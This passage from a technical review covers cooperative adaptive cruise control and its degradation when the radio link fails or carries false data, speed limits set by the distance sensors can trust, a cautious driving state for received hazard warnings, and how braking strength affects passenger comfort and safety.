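Adaptive cruise control (ACC) uses on-board sensors to keep a set time gap to the vehicle ahead. The time gap is the distance divided by the follower's speed, so one second at 25 m/s is 25 m. Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) also uses the leader's acceleration, received by radio, so it can keep a shorter gap. Half a second after a leader starts braking at 3 m/s², it is only 1.5 m/s slower and the gap has shrunk by less than 0.4 m. Radar has little change to measure by then, but the leader can transmit its braking as soon as it begins.

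The acceleration transmitted in this message accounts for roughly 80% of the follower's total control action, according to *Robust model predictive cooperative adaptive cruise control subject to V2V impairments* (2018). Without it, the follower needs a larger gap, which takes time to open. A human driver is little help at such distances. Even so, the first CACC recommendation from the engineering body SAE, issued in October 2023, assumes that a driver supervises the system, according to *Heterogeneous CACC Coexistence* (2025).

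The minimum gap depends partly on string stability, which means that a disturbance does not grow as it passes from car to car. If each car brakes 10% harder than the one ahead, gentle braking at 2 m/s² becomes 4.3 m/s² by the eighth follower. *String Stability Analysis and Design Guidelines for PD Controllers* cites a test in which disturbances grew along a string of eight production cars with ACC.

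A control law in Liu and Wang (2021), in *A Safety Reinforced Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control Strategy*, makes it possible to calculate how much the radio data is worth. The follower's acceleration is

a = kₐ × a_L + kᵥ × (v_L − v) + kₛ × (d − h × v − d₀)

where a_L and v_L are the leader's acceleration and speed, v is the follower's speed, d is the distance between them, d₀ is the distance at standstill and h is the time gap. The three k values determine how strongly the follower reacts to each term. Ordinary ACC has no acceleration term, so kₐ is zero.

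String stability requires that the follower's speed never swings more than the leader's, whether the swings are fast or slow. If delays are ignored and kₐ is between 0 and 1, that gives

kₛ × h² + 2 × kᵥ × h ≥ 2 × (1 − kₐ)

The table uses illustrative values of 0.2 for kₛ and 0.7 for kᵥ. Real delays would lengthen all three gaps.

| Data on the leader's acceleration | kₐ | Minimum time gap | Distance at 25 m/s, plus d₀ |
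|---|---|---|---|
| Received by radio | 0.8 | 0.27 s | 7 m |
| Estimate that captures half of it | 0.5 | 0.65 s | 16 m |
| None (ordinary ACC) | 0 | 1.22 s | 30 m |

The middle row corresponds to an idea in *Graceful degradation of CACC performance subject to unreliable wireless communication* (Ploeg, Semsar-Kazerooni and colleagues, 2013). When messages stop arriving, the follower estimates the leader's acceleration from its on-board sensors and uses the estimate instead of the missing value. In simulations and experiments, this preserved string stability noticeably better than switching to ordinary ACC. The follower needs a longer gap than with a working link, but a shorter one than with ACC.

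Such an estimate has to come from changes in measured speed, so it is sensitive to noise. If two readings a tenth of a second apart are each off by 0.1 m/s, the calculated acceleration can be wrong by 2 m/s². Smoothing reduces the noise but adds delay. The method also works against false messages because the estimate does not use them, but the car must first detect that they are false. In Ghosh and Roy's simulated platoon, detection took up to eight seconds.

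*Advances in Safety and Security of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Keijzer, 2023) describes a controller that plans for several scenarios at once so that it can withstand an attack it has not yet detected. When it detects an attack, it disables the affected radio links.

### Bridging a short interruption

Most radio errors are brief, and Hasan, Girs and Uhlemann warn that declaring a link failed can be premature. A car that opened its gap after every lost message would brake and accelerate all the time. The 2018 CACC design avoids this by having the leader send its predicted acceleration along with its current acceleration. The follower stores the prediction and uses it if the next message is missing, which improved control in tests with experimental vehicles.

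In *Toward Resilient CACC Systems for Automated Vehicles*, by Gorospe, Hasan and colleagues (2025), if a follower receives no data from the car ahead or the leader of the string for a certain time, it switches to data from the nearest available neighbours of those cars. In simulation, this improved safety, string stability and fuel use.

Late messages cause similar problems. *Mitigating Degradation Attacks in Cooperative Autonomous Driving via Intention Sharing* (2026) tested controllers that receive the other vehicle's intended motion, using a vehicle-in-the-loop set-up that combines a vehicle with simulated traffic. One controller limited tracking errors and variations in braking. A more cautious version prioritized keeping the gap, but could need stronger corrections when delays were severe.

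Stored predictions and shared intentions help when messages are late or missing, but they do not protect against a sender whose data is false, because the same sender also supplies the prediction.

### Opening the gap

When the link stays poor, the follower has to drop back. At 25 m/s, widening the gap from 0.3 to 1.2 seconds adds 22.5 m. If the follower brakes at 0.5 m/s² and then accelerates at the same rate to regain its speed, the change takes about 13 seconds, and the car is briefly 12 km/h slower than the leader. Doing this in half the time requires braking four times as hard. If three followers in a string all open their gaps at the original rate at the same time, the third has to brake at 1.5 m/s², because it must also match the braking of the two ahead.

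The follower is still at risk of a collision while the gap is growing. If both cars brake equally hard to a standstill, the follower avoids hitting the leader only if its reaction time is shorter than its time gap, which is 0.3 seconds at the start. An estimate of the leader's acceleration is therefore useful even when the car will end up in ordinary ACC.

One way to reduce the problem is to start widening the gap before the link fails. In *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Variable Time Headway for Graceful Degradation*, Böhm, Schöneberg and colleagues (2026) adjust the gap as the radio delay changes. Their test vehicles have a response delay of 1.2 seconds, so they need a 1.2-second gap with ordinary ACC. With radio data, they can follow at 0.8 seconds by reacting to a "virtual" vehicle, a weighted combination of the two vehicles ahead.

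Any radio delay adds to the 1.2 seconds. If the two vehicles ahead are 0.8 and 1.6 seconds away, the virtual vehicle can be at most 1.6 seconds ahead, so the follower can handle a delay of up to 0.4 seconds by changing only the weights. With a delay of 0.6 seconds, it needs 1.8 seconds in total and has to widen its own gap from 0.8 to 1.0 seconds.

Both reactions occurred in a simulation and in an experiment with four one-tenth-scale vehicles. The first increase in delay had no visible effect on the string. After the second increase, the last vehicle dropped back, then closed up again when the link recovered. The guarantee against collisions applies only once the delay and the gap have settled, and Böhm and colleagues leave the transition to future work. They also note that string stability does not rule out collisions, because one gap can briefly fall to zero even as speed swings shrink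 from car to car.

If the car has to change to ordinary ACC, the two controllers may request different accelerations at the moment of the switch. If CACC requests braking at 0.5 m/s² and ACC at 3 m/s², an immediate switch produces a jolt. A controller can blend the two:

a = (1 − w) × a_CACC + w × a_ACC

where w rises from 0 to 1. Over two seconds, the braking would then increase by 1.25 m/s² each second. *Control reconfiguration for cooperative adaptive cruise control ensuring safety and comfort* (2014) used blending of this kind in real vehicles and obtained a smooth acceleration profile. That experiment covered another car cutting in, though, and not a lost link.

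Liu and Wang use a linear transition when the link fails and report better safety in a simulated string of eight different vehicles. In *MPC-based Controller Switching Strategy for String Stability and Safety of Vehicle Platoons*, Tian, Guo and colleagues (2026) calculate the longest delay CACC can tolerate. Their controller switches gradually to ACC when the delay exceeds that limit. In simulations, some based on recorded traffic, their method improved a safety index by 68% and string stability by 17% compared with existing methods.

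Blending is less suitable when the radio data is false, because the false value keeps influencing the car until w reaches 1. Replacing that value with an on-board estimate at once and then blending would be safer. Even a smooth transition may not be safe. *Distributed Attack-Resilient Platooning Against False Data Injection* (2024) notes that safety after ACC takes over is hard to guarantee when the brakes reach their limit.

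*Self-Healing Hybrid Control as a Proxy for Detection and Mitigation* (2025) describes a controller that avoids changing the car's behaviour. The controller calculates the same command in several equivalent ways from different sensors, and selects one that does not use the corrupted sensor. This worked in simulation, but sensor noise could make the controller switch back and forth rapidly, and a late switch could still destabilise the car.

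*A LiDAR-Driven Fallback Longitudinal Controller for Safer Following in Sudden Braking Scenarios* (Sabry, Del Re and colleagues, 2025) describes a fallback controller that uses only the lidar distance to the vehicle ahead and the follower's own speed. Above 20 km/h, it aims for a gap of 6 m plus the distance it travels in 1.4 seconds. When a simulated leader braked at 6 m/s², the follower stopped in time from 30, 50 and 70 km/h, with 2.3 m to spare at 70 km/h, but collided at 90 km/h.

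At 90 km/h the intended distance is 41 m, so a follower that matched the leader's braking would have had about 1.6 seconds to react. The collision therefore came from the controller's response, not a lack of space. This may be partly because the controller brakes much harder only after the distance shrinks by 0.3 m between two steps. At 20 steps a second, that is a closing speed of 6 m/s, which takes a second to develop if the follower has not yet slowed. A conventional controller that received the leader's speed by radio did worse, avoiding a collision only at 30 and 50 km/h, so a controller's tuning can matter as much as the data it receives.

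### When driving on is unsafe

Excluding a source is dangerous if it provided the only view of a hidden area. If a roadside camera reported a pedestrian behind a parked van before it was excluded, a Kalman filter can keep predicting that person's position with growing uncertainty. But if another pedestrian arrives behind the van after the exclusion, the filter has no estimate to update, so the combined picture does not include that person.

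The software therefore has to record which areas the remaining sensors can observe, much as MATE does with its lidar beams. It should treat the space behind the van as unknown and choose a speed at which the car can stop within the distance it can see. Similarly, if the car has lost a traffic light's broadcast timing and its camera cannot see the light, keeping a wider margin does not help it determine whether it may cross. In 2026, researchers compared stopping with driving on after a car loses traffic-light data.

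Driving on is also unsafe if the remaining sources share the fault. The combined error of 0.17 m calculated for three sensors no longer holds when their errors are related, as they can be in fog. If all three place the pedestrian one metre too far to the left, their average is also off by one metre.

A shared fault can also lead the software to exclude the wrong source. A roadside unit reports positions on a map, while a car's radar measures them relative to the car, so comparing the two requires the car's own position. If that position is off by 2 m, every object from the roadside unit appears 2 m out of place, although the unit is correct. Excluding the unit would remove the contradiction, but the car would still be driving with the wrong position. Before driving on, it should therefore check its position against something independent of both the unit and its own positioning system, such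 as lane markings or a mapped kerb. Van der Ploeg and colleagues did not test a positioning fault, because in their simulation only the roadside unit could be faulty.

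## Slowing down as a precaution

If a vehicle treats part of the road as unknown, it has to drive slowly enough to stop before reaching it. Its trusted distance is the length of road ahead that reliable data still covers. Fog, a bend or a parked van can shorten this distance, and so can the software when it stops using a long-range sensor.

### The speed that a trusted distance allows

At the highest safe speed, the car's stopping distance, v²/2a + v × τ, equals its trusted distance d, where a is the planned deceleration and τ the delay before the brakes act. Multiplying by 2a gives the quadratic equation v² + 2aτv − 2ad = 0, and its positive solution is

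v = −aτ + √(a²τ² + 2ad)

With 40 m of trusted road, a delay of 0.5 seconds and gentle braking of 3 m/s², a car can drive at up to −1.5 + √242.25, or 14.1 m/s (about 51 km/h). If it is prepared to brake at 6 m/s², it can drive at up to about 69 km/h. A car that plans to brake gently must therefore drive more slowly, even though most of the time it has nothing to brake for.

| Trusted distance | Top speed, braking at 3 m/s² | Top speed, braking at 6 m/s² |
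|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 34 km/h | 46 km/h |
| 40 m | 51 km/h | 69 km/h |
| 75 m | 71 km/h | 98 km/h |
| 150 m | 103 km/h | 142 km/h |

The lower speed also gives the car a safety margin. From 51 km/h, it can stop in about 24 m if it brakes harder, at 6 m/s², which leaves 16 m in case an obstacle is closer than expected. A slower detector lowers the permitted speed. If the delay in the 40 m example grows from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, the limit for gentle braking falls from 51 to 42 km/h.

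UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe, applies the same relation in Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The forward sensors must reach at least 75 m for a top speed of 90 km/h and 150 m for 130 km/h, based on braking at 5 m/s². At 70 km/h and above, the required ranges are within 3 m of what the formula gives with a half-second delay. When the sensors cannot reach that far or the car cannot brake that hard, the regulation requires the car to lower its top speed so that it can still stop behind a stationary vehicle. On a slippery road that allows braking at only 3 m/s², a car with a 75 m range would have to slow from 90 to 71 km/h.

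A moving vehicle ahead changes the calculation. For a monitor that checks adaptive cruise control, *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) uses

v = √(v_f² + 2a(d − s))

where v_f is the front car's speed and s is a safety margin. With a front car at 50 km/h, a 10 m margin and braking at 6 m/s², a follower 50 m behind may drive at 93 km/h. The formula has no delay term, but it also ignores how far the front car moves while the follower brakes, which leaves ample room for a half-second delay. If the obstacle is stationary, that room disappears. Half a second at 93 km/h takes 13 m, more than the whole margin.

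### Slowing before the view shortens

A car must slow down before its trusted distance shrinks. Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, simulated a car approaching the crest of a hill at about 15 m/s while its sensor range fell from 50 m to 15 m. To stop within 15 m from that speed, the car would have to brake at 7.5 m/s² even with no delay, but its limit was 5 m/s². With that limit and the simulation's delay of 0.2 seconds, the stopping-distance formula gives a maximum speed of 11.3 m/s, or 41 km/h.

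The researchers compared three versions of the planning software, with and without a stationary vehicle behind the crest. A planner that considered only visible objects kept its speed and could not stop in time. Adding a safety filter, which checks each plan against possible hidden vehicles, prevented the collision. However, the filter did nothing for two seconds and then braked as hard as the car could, whether or not a vehicle was there. If the road was clear, the car then accelerated rapidly until the filter stepped in again. The third planner took the shrinking view into account, so it slowed early, could still stop for the hidden vehicle and never needed the filter.

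Nyberg and colleagues assumed that the car perceives everything within its view correctly. They suggest relaxing this assumption by shrinking the field of view slightly, so that the planner treats the outer part as hidden. Software could handle suspect data the same way. If lidar readings beyond 30 m might be wrong, it could treat everything farther away as hidden and let the planner calculate a suitable speed.

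Hidden road users are a practical problem for driverless cars. Nyberg and colleagues describe three collisions involving Waymo vehicles in 2023 and 2024 in which a bus, a delivery truck or an SUV hid another road user from view. The injuries were minor, and the reports contain no finding of fault.

No car can prepare for everything that might be hidden, since somebody could step out from behind any parked van. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² after a half-second delay could stop in time only if it were travelling below 19 km/h when 5 m from the van's far edge, or below 10 km/h when 2 m away. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, warn that avoiding every hidden hazard in the worst case may be infeasible, or may make the car drive far too cautiously. They propose keeping the probability of harm below a set limit instead. A car could then pass most parked vans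 at a moderate speed and slow further only near a school or after a warning.

### A cautious state for received warnings

A car can use received data to judge when extra caution is worth the lost time. *Leveraging External Hazard Data to Safeguard Automated Driving System* (Hasan, Shakeri and Westphal, German Aerospace Center, 2026) proposes a design in which a received warning can make the car slow gently, but only the car's own sensors can trigger a stop or emergency braking. This fits the earlier calculation, in which gentle slowing was worthwhile even when most alarms were false.

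A program called the Early Hazard Processing System turns V2X data into a simple signal, which it sends to the driving software continuously. The signal consists of a yes-or-no value for whether there is a hazard and an estimate of its distance. The driving software has three states:

- Default: the car drives normally, at up to its usual top speed.
- Cautious: the car has a lower top speed and avoids sideways manoeuvres unless it needs them to prevent a collision or carry out a fallback. It must slow down within the limits of comfortable braking.
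- Fallback: the car asks the driver to take over, performs a minimal risk manoeuvre or makes an emergency manoeuvre.

To decide when to change state, the software needs the distance the car covers while slowing from its usual top speed v_max to its cautious speed v_c:

d_tr = (v_max² − v_c²)/2a_tr

where a_tr is the deceleration. It also uses d_ext, the reported distance to the hazard, and d_int, the distance at which the car's own sensors can detect one. Three conditions govern the changes:

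- Default to cautious: there is a warning, the car's own sensors detect no hazard, and d_int < d_ext ≤ d_int + d_tr.
- Cautious to default: the warning is still active, the car's own sensors detect no hazard, and d_ext ≤ d_int.
- Any state to fallback: the car's own sensors detect the hazard.

Slowing from 90 to 60 km/h at 2 m/s² takes 4.2 seconds and about 87 m, which is (25² − 16.7²)/4 with speeds in m/s. If the sensors reach 75 m, a car that receives a report of a hazard 500 m ahead keeps its speed until the hazard is 162 m away, then slows to reach 60 km/h just as the reported position comes within range.

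The car would slow at once for the obstacle reported at 150 m. At 75 m from the obstacle, it would be down to 65 km/h and could stop by braking at a constant 2.2 m/s². A car still travelling at 90 km/h at that point would have to brake at 4.2 m/s².

The warning has to arrive early enough for this to work. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Know What, Know Why*, tested radio reception at a T-junction in Wuhan with 200 roadside units, and more than 95% of the data packets arrived within 50 m. A vehicle beside the hazard would have to reach cars more than three times that far away, unless a roadside unit closer to them relayed the warning.

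In *CoSel* (2026), by contrast, the driving software treats a pedestrian the same way whether the car's own sensors or a roadside unit reports the person. One test removed every pedestrian from the car's camera images and lidar data, leaving the roadside unit as the only source, and the software still reacted to them. In the same situation, the German design would slow to its cautious speed and then return to normal driving, because the car's own sensors would never confirm the pedestrian. But if the roadside unit reports a pedestrian who isn't there, software that treats both sources alike can be expected to brake as hard as it would for a real one.

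Equal treatment did not prevent collisions when a pedestrian appeared suddenly. In 40 of the 72 *CoSel* stress tests, a pedestrian stepped out from behind an obstruction, and the car hit the pedestrian in 11 of those 40. Nine of those collisions happened in the 18 tests where the pedestrian entered the lane about a second after becoming visible, which was too late for the car to stop from its approach speed.

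### The time lost to a false warning

A false warning delays the car by about two seconds. Compared with driving on at 90 km/h, slowing to 60 km/h at 2 m/s² loses 0.7 seconds, and accelerating back at 1 m/s² loses another 1.4. If the car holds 60 km/h until it has passed the reported position, the last 75 m add 1.5 seconds, for a total delay of about 3.6 seconds.

One such delay hardly matters to a passenger, but a faulty roadside unit can repeat the same warning to every car. If 1,000 cars an hour each lose two seconds, they lose about 33 minutes in total for every hour the fault lasts. On a road with a false warning every kilometre, a trip at 90 km/h would take about 5% longer. These figures leave out delays to the cars behind, which also have to slow down.

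A correct warning can also make cars slow unnecessarily. Sun and colleagues point out that when a roadside unit detects a pedestrian, current systems send the same message to all nearby vehicles, whatever their lane or direction. They simulated messages that also describe the hazard and its position, so that unaffected vehicles can keep their speed. On an expressway in light traffic, the benefit was clearest when the unit was near the entrance, where cars were still adjusting their distances. The benefit was small at the centre of an intersection because cars had to give way anyway. The hazard signal in the German design has no field for the lane, so the program that produces it would have to filter out irrelevant warnings first.

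Repeated slowing could also become an approval issue. The new UN regulation on automated driving systems, No. 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), came with draft guidance on "unreasonable disruption" of traffic. *ADS guidance and interpretation* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) summarises a British proposal from April to clarify that normal interactions are acceptable even if other drivers have to adjust their speed, for example when a vehicle slows for traffic lights. Slowing every day for the same non-existent obstacle would be harder to defend as normal interaction.

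### The simulation results

Hasan and colleagues tested their design in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with a stationary hazard blocking the car's lane on a motorway. The default car drove at a nominal 90 km/h, chosen to be comparable with existing Level 3 systems, and the cautious speed was 60 km/h. In a third setting, the hazard was 50 m closer than the warning indicated. They ran each setting ten times.

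| | No warning | Accurate warning | Hazard 50 m closer than reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed when own sensors detected the hazard | 86.5 km/h | 59.6 km/h | 71.5 km/h |
| Time to collision | 3.10 s | 4.50 s | 3.73 s |
| Average required deceleration | 3.31 m/s² | 1.27 m/s² | 1.96 m/s² |

In all three settings, the car's own sensors detected the hazard at 74 to 75 m, so the differences in time to collision come from speed. Dividing 74.5 m by the three speeds gives 3.10, 4.50 and 3.75 seconds, almost exactly the simulated times. The simulation confirms that the software changed state and slowed the car as intended, but the size of the benefit follows from the chosen speeds. The ten runs add little evidence because they repeated nearly identical conditions, and the times to collision within each setting had a standard deviation of about 0.02 seconds or less.

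The deceleration figures are averages over the approach, so they understate the highest deceleration required. At the point of detection, the required deceleration, calculated as v²/2d, was about 3.9 m/s² without a warning and about 1.8 and 2.6 m/s² with the two kinds of warning. With either warning, it stayed below 3 m/s², which Hasan and colleagues use as the limit of comfortable braking. Without a warning, it was above that limit for most of the approach.

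The result for the misplaced hazard depends on the size of the error. A car that slows at 2 m/s² from 162 m before the reported position would be travelling at about 70 km/h when it detected the hazard if the hazard were 25 m closer than reported, and at 79 km/h if it were 50 m closer. The simulated car was travelling at 71.5 km/h, slower than the 79 km/h calculated here, so it probably braked harder or started sooner. If the hazard is 87 m closer, the car detects it before starting to slow, so the warning has no effect.

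In the simulation, the warning makes braking more comfortable but isn't needed to prevent a crash. A car with a 75 m range can already stop from 90 km/h by braking at 5 m/s², the basis of the UNECE requirement. A warning could matter more on a bend where the car can see only 40 m. With a half-second delay, a car at 90 km/h would need to brake at 11.4 m/s² to stop in that distance, which is more than its tyres can provide, while a car at 60 km/h would need 4.4 m/s². But a car that already adjusts its speed to its trusted distance would approach the bend at no more than 64 km/h even without a warning, so the warning is most valuable when the car has overestimated how far it can see.

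### Is the car ever less safe with warnings?

Hasan and colleagues argue that a car with their design is at least as safe as the same car without it. They distinguish five cases. The speeds below assume the car normally travels at 90 km/h, slows at 2 m/s² and accelerates again at 1 m/s².

| Case | Reaction | Speed when own sensors detect the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate warning | Slows fully | 60 km/h |
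| Warning without a hazard | Slows, then speeds up | no hazard |
| Hazard without a warning | None | 90 km/h |
| Hazard 50 m closer than reported | Slows partly | 79 km/h |
| Hazard 50 m farther than reported | Slows, then starts to speed up | 70 km/h |

The argument relies on the speed in the last column never exceeding the 90 km/h of a car that receives no warnings. It holds for a single stationary hazard on an otherwise empty road. It is weaker when the sensors cannot see the reported position, when warnings keep coming, or when there are other vehicles.

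If the hazard is farther away than reported, the car may reach the point where its sensors should detect it, detect nothing and accelerate towards the real hazard. With an error of 50 m, it is still 20 km/h slower than an unwarned car, but with an error of about 174 m, it is back at 90 km/h and the warning has been useless. The driver behind then sees the car brake, speed up and brake again, possibly hard. Hasan and colleagues did not simulate this case. A simple remedy would be for the car to stay cautious for as long as the hazard could still lie ahead. Holding 60 km/h for another 50 m adds only one second to the trip.

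A more serious problem is that the condition for returning to normal driving does not distinguish an empty road from a blocked view. It requires only that the sensors detect nothing and that the reported distance is within their nominal range. In a conference talk, Hasan and colleagues used a hazard behind a curve to illustrate the need for warnings. If that curve limits the view to 40 m, a car with a nominal range of 75 m would start to accelerate while the hazard was still out of sight. It would lose part of its advantage when the warning was most useful. The software should therefore check that the sensors have a clear view of the reported position before it leaves the cautious state.

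The conditions also don't cover a warning that is cancelled, or lost over the radio link, while the car is slowing. Taken literally, they would keep the car in the cautious state, because returning to normal driving requires an active warning. Hasan and colleagues leave delays and lost messages to future work.

The design assumes that warnings come from authentic senders, although their content may be uncertain, late or incomplete. But a certified sender can still transmit false data, as the discussion of signatures showed. Because the car only slows gently, one false message does little harm. However, the software keeps no record of earlier warnings, so a steady stream of false ones could hold a car at 60 km/h indefinitely. Recording each sender's past errors, similar to the anomaly history in CADCA, would let the software give less weight to a source whose warnings repeatedly prove false.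 It would have to do this carefully, because a roadside unit that has often been wrong may still send a correct warning.

The researchers also conclude that a false warning creates no risk of a rear-end crash, because the braking stays within comfortable limits. That is plausible when the driver behind is attentive and keeps a reasonable distance, but it is an assumption, because the simulation contained no following vehicles. Whether a following driver can stop in time depends on the gap, the driver's reaction time and how hard the car in front brakes. Slow driving is also a hazard on a motorway where others are travelling at 120 km/h. Because the cautious state suppresses ordinary lane changes, a car in a middle lane could not move over to let faster traffic pass.

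Finally, the comparison holds only if the car's usual speed stays the same. A manufacturer might let cars take bends faster because it expects them to be warned of any hazard. If no warning came, the car would reach the hazard at a higher speed than before. That would make this case more dangerous than the original system, although Hasan and colleagues treat the two as equal.

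## How hard to brake

A vehicle that reacts to suspect data must choose how hard to brake and how quickly to increase the braking. Harder braking shortens the stop, which helps if the hazard is real, but it is rougher on passengers and gives the driver behind less room to stop. The calculations so far have assumed decelerations from 2 to 6 m/s², and the two ends of that range feel very different to people.

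### What passengers feel

When a car brakes, a passenger's body keeps moving forward until the seat, the belt or the legs slow it down. At 3 m/s², slowing a 70 kg passenger takes a force of 210 N, about the weight of 21 kg. Jerk, the rate at which deceleration builds up, determines how much time the passenger has to brace. At 1 m/s³, deceleration reaches 3 m/s² in three seconds, but at 10 m/s³ it takes only 0.3 seconds, before most people can respond deliberately.

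*Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles* (de Winkel, Irmak and colleagues, 2023) measured how acceleration and jerk affect discomfort. 23 people sat in a moving driving simulator with their eyes closed. Each person felt 136 short pulses, with peaks of 0.4 to 2 m/s², and rated the discomfort of each pulse with a number. They then matched their numbers to words. Forward pulses felt "bad" above 1.23 m/s², "very bad" above 1.89 and "terrible" above 2.12. For backward pulses, which push the body the way braking does, each threshold was 0.1 m/s² lower. The figure for "terrible" is a slight extrapolation, because the strongest pulse was 2 m/s².

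The effect of jerk was less clear. Higher jerk reduced discomfort for 12 participants and increased it for six. At a given peak, a pulse with higher jerk was also shorter. Some people hardly minded the brief push, while others disliked the stronger kick. A stop from motorway speed lasts several seconds however it begins, so this result does not support abrupt braking. *User evaluation of comfortable deceleration profiles for highly automated driving* (Horn, Rossner and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier experiments in which jerk affected comfort more than acceleration did.

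Surprise makes the same movement feel worse. People in the simulator said that not knowing what was coming was uncomfortable in itself. *Acceleration and Comfort in Public Ground Transportation*, an older transit paper, reports that seated airline passengers who are expecting a smooth take-off at 0.5 g (4.9 m/s²) do not find it uncomfortable.

Braking because of suspect data often surprises passengers, who may see no reason for it on the road. Losing data transmitted to the car can also make ordinary driving rougher. Guo, Hajjaj and Griffor point out in *Improving Ride Comfort in Automated Vehicles Using V2I Communication at Intersections* that a car relying only on its own sensors may respond abruptly when a traffic light changes, whereas one that receives the signal timing can start slowing beforehand.

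### Comfort and trust in real cars

Horn and colleagues tested three ways of braking on a closed track in Germany. Their 36 participants, aged 19 to 63, sat in the driver's seat of an automated VW Golf, with a safety driver beside them. Two of the three imitated a professional chauffeur, who released the accelerator, let the car coast for about two seconds and then pressed the brake.

| Profile | How the braking builds up | Peak deceleration |
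|---|---|---|
| One-step | at 0.6 m/s³ | 1.0 m/s² |
| Gentle two-step | at 1.0 m/s³ to 0.5 m/s², two-second pause, then at 0.3 m/s³ | 1.0 m/s² |
| Firm two-step | same first step and pause, then at 0.6 m/s³ | 1.5 m/s² |

The car slowed for two curves and a speed-limit sign, and stopped at a stop sign. Each participant experienced every profile twice, once watching the road and once playing a game on a smartphone.

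All three profiles had average ratings above 6 on a scale from 1 (uncomfortable) to 7 (comfortable). This left little room for differences between them, and none was statistically significant. In the rankings, however, participants put the gentle two-step profile first significantly more often than the firm one. It also came first more often than the one-step profile, but that difference was not significant. Some participants described the firm version as "jerky" or "risky". The game made no significant difference to comfort, and half of the 34 people in the analysis said they had barely noticed the car's movements while playing.

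Horn and colleagues suggest the gentle two-step profile, with a peak of 1.0 m/s², for everyday driving. At that rate a car needs more than 312 m to stop from 25 m/s, so it could not stop in time for an obstacle reported 150 m ahead. Their track had no other traffic, and every braking manoeuvre had an obvious reason. The two-step pattern may still suit a car that eases off the accelerator at a first alarm and waits for stronger evidence before braking harder, since passengers would feel a light tug first.

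The same lead author, now publishing as Carlowitz, tested stronger braking in a later track study, *Balancing comfort and efficiency* (Carlowitz, Madigan and Goodridge, 2026). In it, 41 people rode in an automated car that braked at 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 m/s² for pedestrian crossings and blind intersections. They generally preferred the two lower rates but accepted 3.5 m/s² when a pedestrian came into view more unexpectedly. At the intersections, the braking rate affected comfort more than whether another vehicle was approaching did.

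People in a real car preferred braking at 2.5 m/s² to harder braking, although the simulator results would make it worse than "terrible". A single comfort limit therefore cannot cover both situations. Being able to see the road probably explains part of the difference, but the simulator also used isolated pushes and a different rating method.

Seeing why the car brakes also seems to matter for passengers' trust. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025), participants rated their comfort continuously during automated drives with and without a pedestrian. Comfort dipped slightly as the car braked for the pedestrian and generally rose once it had stopped. Some participants said a timely stop in the calm driving style increased their trust. A stop for a false message doesn't offer this reassurance, because nobody appears in front of the car.

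There is less evidence on jerk and perceived safety. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) suggests, in an exploratory analysis, that people felt less safe when the car's movements were jerkier, but the researchers warn that this may apply only to their overtaking scenario. In interviews for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), one expert said that harsh braking can feel like a loss of control, and another said that anxious occupants may override the system. Discomfort could therefore create a safety risk, for example if a passenger presses the accelerator during a justified stop.

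### Standing, unbelted and frail passengers

An unneeded stop can injure a passenger who isn't wearing a seat belt, even if the vehicle hits nothing. On 20 February 2020, an automated shuttle in Columbus, Ohio, stopped suddenly from 7.1 mph (11.4 km/h), and one of its two passengers slid from her seat to the floor. She sought medical attention, according to *Connected Electric Autonomous Vehicles (CEAV)*, an account by Smart Columbus, the city programme behind the service. The manufacturer, EasyMile, traced the stop to a slight deviation in the steering.

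NHTSA then barred 16 EasyMile shuttles in ten states from carrying passengers while it examined the case, as Insurance Journal (2020) reported. EasyMile said the shuttle had made an emergency stop "as it is programmed to do for safety". The remedies included seat belts and more instructions for passengers. Smart Columbus (2020) also planned adjustments to make sudden stops rarer, but did not expect to eliminate them.

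At that speed the shuttle could have stopped within about 5 m by braking at only 1 m/s². A steering deviation may require a prompt stop, but the shuttle need not brake hard if the road ahead is clear. A hard stop is shorter at low speed, but it pushes passengers just as strongly.

Standing passengers lose their balance at decelerations that a belted passenger would tolerate. In *Identifying and Characterizing Types of Balance Recovery Strategies Among Females and Males*, Xu, Silvano and colleagues (2021) had 24 healthy volunteers stand on a moving platform that imitated a bus, wearing a harness and with nothing to hold. The table shows how many at least partly regained their balance when facing forward or backward.

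| Platform movement | Peak | Time to reach peak | Facing forwards | Facing backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle braking | 1.0 m/s² | 4.4 s | 79% | 71% |
| Abrupt acceleration | 1.5 m/s² | 0.2 s | 79% | 74% |
| Firm braking | 2.5 m/s² | 2.2 s | 83% | 50% |
| Strong acceleration | 3.0 m/s² | 0.8 s | 13% | 4% |

The result for firm braking looks good partly because the researchers excluded some volunteers for safety, so only 18 of the 24 took that test. If the other six had all fallen, the success rates would have been about 63% and 38%. Almost nobody withstood the 3.0 m/s² pulse. It was an acceleration, but it pushes a backward-facing passenger in the same direction, relative to the body, as braking pushes a forward-facing one. The most abrupt pulse caused far less trouble because its peak was only half as high. For standing passengers, a low peak therefore appears to matter more than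 a gradual start.

Xu and colleagues cite earlier recommended limits of 1.0 m/s² for people standing without support and 2.0 m/s² for people using handrails. Buses commonly exceed both limits in normal service. The volunteers were 34 years old on average, but women over 65 have a disproportionate share of non-collision injuries on buses and trams. *Human Response to Longitudinal Perturbations of Standing Passengers on Public Transport* also notes that people above 65 to 70 have a higher risk of falls and injuries.

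Emergency braking far exceeds these levels. In *Crash Safety Considerations for Speed-Limited ADS Shuttles*, Reichert, Kan and Park (2024) simulated shuttle passengers during braking at 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0 g (4.9 to 9.8 m/s²). Some of the simulated passengers faced sideways or backwards, as many shuttle seats do.

A shuttle can protect its standing passengers by driving more slowly, so that it rarely needs to brake hard. With 20 m of trusted road and a half-second delay before braking, a shuttle that brakes at 3 m/s² can travel at up to 34 km/h. The limit falls to 29 km/h at 2 m/s², for standing passengers with handrails, and to 21 km/h at 1 m/s², for those without support. Software that detects whether anybody is standing could set the speed limit accordingly.

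### Where the limits of 3 and 6 m/s² come from

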